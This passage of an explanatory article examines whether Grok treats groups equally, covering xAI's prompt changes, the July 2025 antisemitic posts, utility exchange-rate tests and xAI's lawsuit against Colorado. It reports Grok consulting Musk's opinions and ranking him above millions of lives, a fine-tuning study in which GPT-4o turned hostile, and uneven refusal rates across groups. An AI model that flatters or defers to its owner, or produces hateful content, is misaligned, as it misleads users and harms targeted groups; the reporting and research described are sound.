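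The mistake also raised doubts about the reviews that xAI had promised in May. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked what checks the company had introduced. They also asked whether there were signs of antisemitism before the July update and, if so, why xAI released it anyway.

### Forty-one questions under different prompts

Changing the system prompt shifted the politics of Grok's answers, whatever part the prompt played on July 8. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how Times reporters tested this by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API. They repeated the questions under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates to compare the answers.

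Under the July 11 prompt, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So the prompts had a large effect, but xAI couldn't use them to move every answer in the same direction.

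A few of the answers show what changed:

| Subject | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 | Couldn't say without "neutral statistics" (May 16) | The left, by number of incidents (July 6) |
| Number of genders | "Potentially infinite" (July 8) | Two (July 11) |
| Greatest threat to Western civilization | Misinformation | Low fertility rates |

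The last change followed a complaint from Musk, who had promised to "fix that by morning" (WUSF, 2025). Low birth rates are one of his own main worries.

A move to the right or left isn't in itself unequal treatment. People of every group can disagree about taxes, and statistics can't settle what the greatest threat to civilization is. But the question about violence has a factual answer. NPR notes that right-wing violence has been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since at least 2001. An instruction to make well-substantiated claims led Grok to stop dodging that question and make a claim the evidence doesn't support.

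The test probably can't settle what caused the Hitler posts. If the reporters relied on the published prompts, their reconstruction left out the old instructions that xAI blamed. On July 15 xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes moved Grok back toward neutrality.

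### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4 soon had a different problem, which was that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering political questions. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. AFP describes a similar case involving New York's mayoral election, in which Grok checked the polls, then looked for Musk's views, and said that the proposals of the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, could conflict with "Elon's vision".

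AFP found that Grok cited Musk only occasionally, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that it did not look up his views when asked about the best type of mango. The wording of a question also mattered. When asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer that compared a range of sources.

The published prompt contained no instruction to look up Musk's views. Willison guessed that Grok had inferred that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so used his views as a guide to its own. xAI gave almost the same explanation, saying that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none and searched for the company's or Musk's instead. This seems to have been less deliberate than the February instruction, but it again gave Musk special status. Equal candour would mean giving his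 posts no more weight than anyone else's posts backed by the same evidence.

On July 13 xAI added a comment to the prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. Two days later it added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

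xAI fixed a second problem on July 15, which Willison (2025) also describes. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about the previous week's posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked".

Outsiders could follow these repairs because xAI posted them on GitHub. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed xAI and Anthropic as the only two of eight AI companies that disclosed their system prompts. xAI has since become less diligent about publishing them. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, still credits xAI with regular releases but dates the last update to December 2025. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the system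 prompts for its chat products.

Willison notes that xAI released the code of its coding assistant Grok Build, including the system prompt, in July 2026. That prompt does not govern @grok. When @grok posted its vulgar roasts in March 2026, xAI's latest published prompts were about three months old.

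## Whether removing protections for groups makes treatment equal

The posts of July 2025 gave both Musk's critics and his defenders material for an argument about what happens when a developer drops group-specific protections. Musk has never set out the case for dropping them step by step, but his statements amount to three premises:

1. Other chatbots protect some groups more than others.
2. This is unfair to the groups with less protection, and it makes the chatbots less truthful.
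3. If a developer removes the protections, the chatbot will treat every group alike.

The joke tests support the first premise well. ChatGPT joked about Christians but not Muslims in 2023, and Grok's rivals later refused far more jokes about some groups than about others.

The second premise is that the protections are both unfair and untruthful. Whether they are unfair depends on whether the same joke harms each group equally. Someone who thinks a joke about an often-attacked minority does more harm may find extra caution fair. The claim about truthfulness holds only for some protections. Refusing to write a limerick about Nigerians doesn't involve saying anything false, but a chatbot is less candid about a group if it withholds a well-established crime statistic that it gives for another.

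The third premise is a prediction about how a program will behave, and most of the dispute is about whether it is true.

### What critics concluded from July 2025

The Forward's *How Grok’s Nazi escapade perfectly captured our antisemitic moment* argues that Grok went from rejecting political correctness to antisemitism, as people often do. It attributes this both to an instruction not to be afraid of offending people and to the posts Grok was taking in from X, where open antisemitism had spread after Musk cut back moderation.

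According to the article, the hostility fell on Jews in particular because antisemitism works as a conspiracy theory, offering hidden knowledge to anyone willing to ignore a taboo. If that is right, an instruction to ignore taboos is more dangerous for Jews than for most groups, even though it names no group. The theory that Jews run the newspapers becomes more convincing when newspapers decline to print it, unlike the stereotype that Scots are stingy.

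Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* disputes the third premise on different grounds. Somebody has to decide which media are biased and which claims are well substantiated, so a chatbot without political correctness still has its developer's politics. Techdirt doesn't think any developer can eliminate bias, and wants users to choose their own values, sources and filters. That would reduce Musk's power over Grok, but it wouldn't make Grok treat groups equally, because a user who dislikes Muslims could choose filters that reflect that dislike.

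An experiment by the psychologists Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead is better evidence than Grok's posts that training text isn't neutral between groups. The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says* describes how they had GPT-4 Turbo invent 252 Jewish and non-Jewish Americans and write a short biography of each. Then they removed the names and any mention of religion, and asked ChatGPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek and 378 people to rate the characters. The Jewish characters were rated more intelligent and efficient but less warm and likable, which matches an old stereotype. The stereotype appeared even though OpenAI had trained its model to suppress offensive answers.

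The researchers didn't test Grok, and portraying a fictional accountant as slightly cold is much milder than praising Hitler. But the result makes it hard to believe a model would be even-handed by default. If the posts a chatbot reads contain far more conspiracy theories about Jews than about Methodists, removing every restraint on repeating them won't make it treat the two groups alike.

### Models that Musk didn't make

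Other companies' models can also turn hostile when their restraints weaken. In 2025 Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio, a software company that does AI safety research, gave GPT-4o a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on examples of code with security flaws. The code had nothing to do with race or religion. When they asked the altered model more than 10,000 neutral, open-ended questions about the futures it preferred for various groups of people, some of its answers were horrific. Tikvah (2025), a Jewish educational organisation, reports that the writer Abraham Socher used these findings to argue that outbursts like Grok's aren't limited to chatbots subject to Musk's whims.

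The experiment shows that a change that mentions no group can alter what a model writes about groups. It is less useful as a test of Musk's policy, because Berg and Rosenblatt taught the model to do something harmful, and it may have generalised from bad code to other bad behaviour. A developer who only deletes an instruction to be careful with jokes about Muslims isn't teaching the model to do harm.

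In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, reports its tests of 17 open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It gave each model ten prompts, ten times each. None of the models refused a prompt built on an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and requests for Holocaust denial material produced harmful content 14% of the time. The ADL also tested two of OpenAI's closed models for comparison. GPT-4o refused 82% of the prompts and produced no harmful content, while the newer GPT-5 refused 69% and produced harmful content in 26% of cases.

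OpenAI doesn't market GPT-5 as an anti-woke chatbot. The ADL suspects that its score fell because OpenAI had designed it to give partial, safe answers where GPT-4o would simply refuse. The scoring also relied partly on keywords, such as "kill" and "racist", so it could mistake criticism of racism for racism. The study didn't include Grok, and its scores measure safety in general, not whether Jews fare worse than other groups. But it does suggest that loosening a chatbot's restraints can lead to more answers that the ADL considers harmful, even when the company's reasons have nothing to do with wokeness.

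### Could one rule cover every group?

Musk's defenders can reasonably reply that one faulty update in July 2025 is weak evidence about a policy. Two of the three instructions that xAI blamed had nothing to do with political correctness, so the failure may not have come from allowing politically incorrect claims. Grok 4 later ran with a line permitting such claims and did not start praising Hitler.

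The comparison is slightly too favorable to xAI, because the third instruction was about offending politically correct people. But the reply is right that a developer has more than two options. It can drop its special rules for particular groups and keep rules that apply to everyone, such as checking an accusation before repeating it or not praising mass murder. The first rule would have protected both Liverpool fans and Jews, and neither rule requires a chatbot to be politically correct.

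This reply saves the policy by changing the third premise. Treatment becomes more equal because the developer adds or keeps good general rules, not just because it removes the special ones. The developer also has to check that the general rules work equally well for each group. For example, a chatbot could follow a rule against slurs consistently and still miss slurs that are rare in its training text.

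### The complaint that Grok is still woke

Some critics on the right also reject the third premise, but they think the training text leans the other way. James Weitz asked Grok in late 2024 whether it was woke, yes or no, and reports in *Elon's Monster* that it answered "Yes."

Weitz's main example is a 1947 study in which the psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark asked black children to choose between brown and white dolls. People often cite the study as proof that segregated schools harmed black children's self-esteem. Weitz points out that 71% of the children in integrated northern schools said the brown doll looked bad, compared with 49% in segregated southern schools. Grok left this out and repeated the popular account. Weitz blames training text written mostly by people who share the left's assumptions.

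If Weitz's figures are right, Grok was wrong to leave them out, and a truth-seeking chatbot should have caught the problem. But ChatGPT and Gemini made much the same mistake, as Weitz says, so the omission may show only that the popular account is far more common in the training text than the original results. His yes-or-no question is weaker evidence, because Grok said no when he asked it again after finishing his research.

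Jordan Peterson made a similar complaint, and Musk told him that Grok had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense". Lee (2025), a Bloomberg columnist writing a month before the antisemitic posts, disagrees in *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*. He argues that credible sources support many conclusions the right calls woke, so xAI can avoid those conclusions only by making Grok more ignorant. This is convincing for the effectiveness of vaccines, but less so for the benefits of diversity programmes, another of his examples, because researchers disagree more about them and the answer depends on the programme. Sources can agree because the evidence is strong, or because they copied one another, as may have happened with the dolls.

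The Forward and Weitz would agree on very little, but both say that a model takes on the slant of its training text. If they are right, when a developer only removes a chatbot's protections for groups, how it treats those groups will depend on the slant of that text.

### How to measure an exchange rate

Musk's boast to Rogan that only Grok weighs human lives equally was about equal weight, and it relies on a different kind of test. The method comes from *Utility Engineering*, a paper that the Center for AI Safety published in February 2025. Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, later repeated the experiment on newer models. It works like this:

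1. The researcher writes a list of outcomes that differ in the group and the number of people, such as "10 Finns survive a terminal illness" and "1 Peruvian survives a terminal illness".
2. The model sees two outcomes at a time and must choose one. The researcher repeats this for thousands of pairs.
3. A statistical program gives each outcome a score, called its utility, that best explains the choices. An outcome that usually wins gets a high score.
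4. The researcher looks for numbers of people in two groups that have the same score. Their ratio is the exchange rate.

Suppose saving one Peruvian scores 5, while saving 10, 20 and 40 Finns scores 4, 5 and 6 respectively. Saving 20 Finns scores the same as saving one Peruvian, so the exchange rate is 20 to 1.

In Arctotherium's October 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person an eighth as much as saving a black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian. GPT-5 valued nonwhite groups almost equally, but valued white people a twentieth as much. Most models also preferred saving women to saving men. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that valued people roughly equally across both race and sex.

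This is probably the test Musk had in mind, though his remark about the German and the Nigerian seems to combine two results. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-4o valued Nigerians roughly 20 times as much as Americans. That test compared countries and did not specify race or sex. The ratio for white people came from the later test of GPT-5.

The method faces two main objections. One is that a model's answers can depend heavily on the wording. The comparison of countries used questions about deaths, while the race results above come from questions about saving people from illness, and a model may not have the same exchange rate for both. The other is that the model has no neutral option, so a forced choice records a preference even if the model would have called two lives equally valuable.

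The second objection can explain why a model always picks one Peruvian over one Finn, since a model that is indifferent between them still has to pick somebody and may always pick the Peruvian. It explains an exchange rate of twenty to one less well, because an indifferent model should still choose ten Finns over one Peruvian. A model with that exchange rate must sometimes choose to save fewer people. Musk's description would be justified if the model did so because it values Finns less, but not if it treats the question as one about which group deserves sympathy and gives little weight to the number of people saved.

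Arctotherium worries that military analysts might rely on a model without knowing its preferences. That would be serious, but a model's forced choices between strangers don't show how it would plan an evacuation.

Grok's result still counts in Musk's favour, since the same objections apply to every model and only Grok weighed lives equally. But it doesn't support the third premise. Arctotherium believes xAI produced the result deliberately, because it matches Musk's views so closely, and urged the company to publish its method. If that guess is correct, xAI trained Grok 4 Fast to weigh lives equally rather than simply removing protections. The result also covers only one model from 2025, and xAI has released several since.

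### Musk and the "fake gods"

In November 2025, soon after Musk's boast, Grok posted replies on X that ranked him above other people and even above millions of lives. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, the use of questions designed to provoke a bad answer. Such prompting may explain why the replies were so extreme, but people also write leading questions about other celebrities. A test of race and sex can't detect this kind of inequality, because a chatbot could rate every race the same and still rate its owner's life above the lives of a whole city.

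xAI had by then told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's beliefs. A chatbot can follow that instruction and still flatter him, since it concerns his opinions and not his worth.

Grok's replies about religion in October 2026 are a better test of whether it is equally candid about all groups than of whether it gives them equal weight. A user gave it a picture of Jesus among many other figures and asked it to remove the false gods. The original picture had 14 million views, and the other figures included Marvel's Thor, Egyptian and Aztec deities, Satan and the founders of other world religions, according to The Catholic Herald's *Grok AI affirms the divinity of Christ* (2026). Grok returned an image of Jesus alone. The Christian Post's *Grok AI chatbot affirms divinity of Christ, citing historical record* (2026) reports that when someone asked why, Grok answered that Jesus "did not qualify"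 as a fake god.

Grok cited Paul, Josephus and Tacitus as early sources for Jesus's life. They are good evidence that he existed, but a historian can accept all three without believing that he was divine. When another user asked whether God had raised Jesus from the dead, Grok said yes, "based on the biblical record and historical evidence for the empty tomb". Yet it rejected Muhammad's Night Journey to Jerusalem on a winged creature because the story rests only on Islamic texts, even though the accounts of the empty tomb come from Christian texts. Grok could have accepted both miracles on the word of believers, or said that history can't confirm either, but it held Islam to a stricter standard than Christianity.

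IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Chatbot Stated Jesus Did Not Qualify as a Fake God* (2026) reports that Grok later disclaimed any personal religious belief, despite its confession of faith. The request was also difficult, since any edit would have implied that somebody's god was false. Grok could have asked which figures the user meant, or left them all in.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over a state law against discrimination by AI. The dispute is again about whether equal treatment means ignoring groups or correcting for differences between them, but this time the outcome could affect who gets jobs and mortgages.

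The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, religion, age, disability or several other characteristics. Developers of "high-risk" systems had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from it, and each violation could cost $20,000. A system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in, an important decision in areas such as employment, lending, housing or health care. The law therefore had little to do with whether @grok insults Hindus. PPC Land (2026) explains that xAI considers Grok high-risk because recruiters use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers use it in underwriting.

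The law exempted the use of a system solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that this makes the law one-sided. In its complaint, which Fox News quotes, the company accuses the state of separating "discrimination that Colorado disfavors" from discrimination that it favours. xAI also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), the company says Grok would have to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice.

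The free-speech argument doesn't fit easily with xAI's marketing. To show that Grok's output is protected speech, the complaint describes the choice of training data, system prompts and guardrails as editorial judgments that reflect the company's philosophy and values. Techdirt made much the same point as a criticism. A company can make editorial judgments and still seek the truth, as a newspaper can, but those judgments are hard to reconcile with the idea that Grok is simply what remains once a developer stops imposing its politics.

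The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit the states' power to regulate AI. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) objects to both the diversity exemption and the duty to prevent unintentional differences in results. Suppose a lender's model never sees an applicant's race but relies on postcodes, and so rejects black applicants more often than white applicants who are equally likely to repay. The department argues that developers could fix such a gap only by calibrating their systems by race, and that this would itself be discrimination.

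That is a real risk if a developer just raises some applicants' scores until the totals match. But the developer could instead replace the postcode with a better predictor of repayment, which would assess individuals more accurately and might also narrow the gap. The exemption is narrower than it sounds in the suit. As worded, it lets a hospital use AI to find more men to apply for nursing jobs, but not to prefer them once they have applied. xAI is still right that the exemption isn't neutral, since it permits outreach for some purposes and not for others.

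Colorado has barely defended the law. State Representative Brianna Titone, one of its lead sponsors, told The Colorado Sun that the suit looked like a "fishing expedition" and misinterpreted the core of the law. Attorney General Phil Weiser's office declined to comment. Weiser had called the law problematic before xAI sued, and in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he urged legislators to delay it by a year if they couldn't fix it.

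Colorado replaced its AI Act on May 14, 2026, before it took effect. The new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights in automated decisions, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

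The case remains open. An April 27 order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from enforcing the old law or its replacement until two weeks after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block enforcement. xAI hasn't yet requested the injunction and has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to do so. By mid-November the court hadn't ruled on whether the diversity exemption was constitutional, and it may never need to, because the old law has been replaced.
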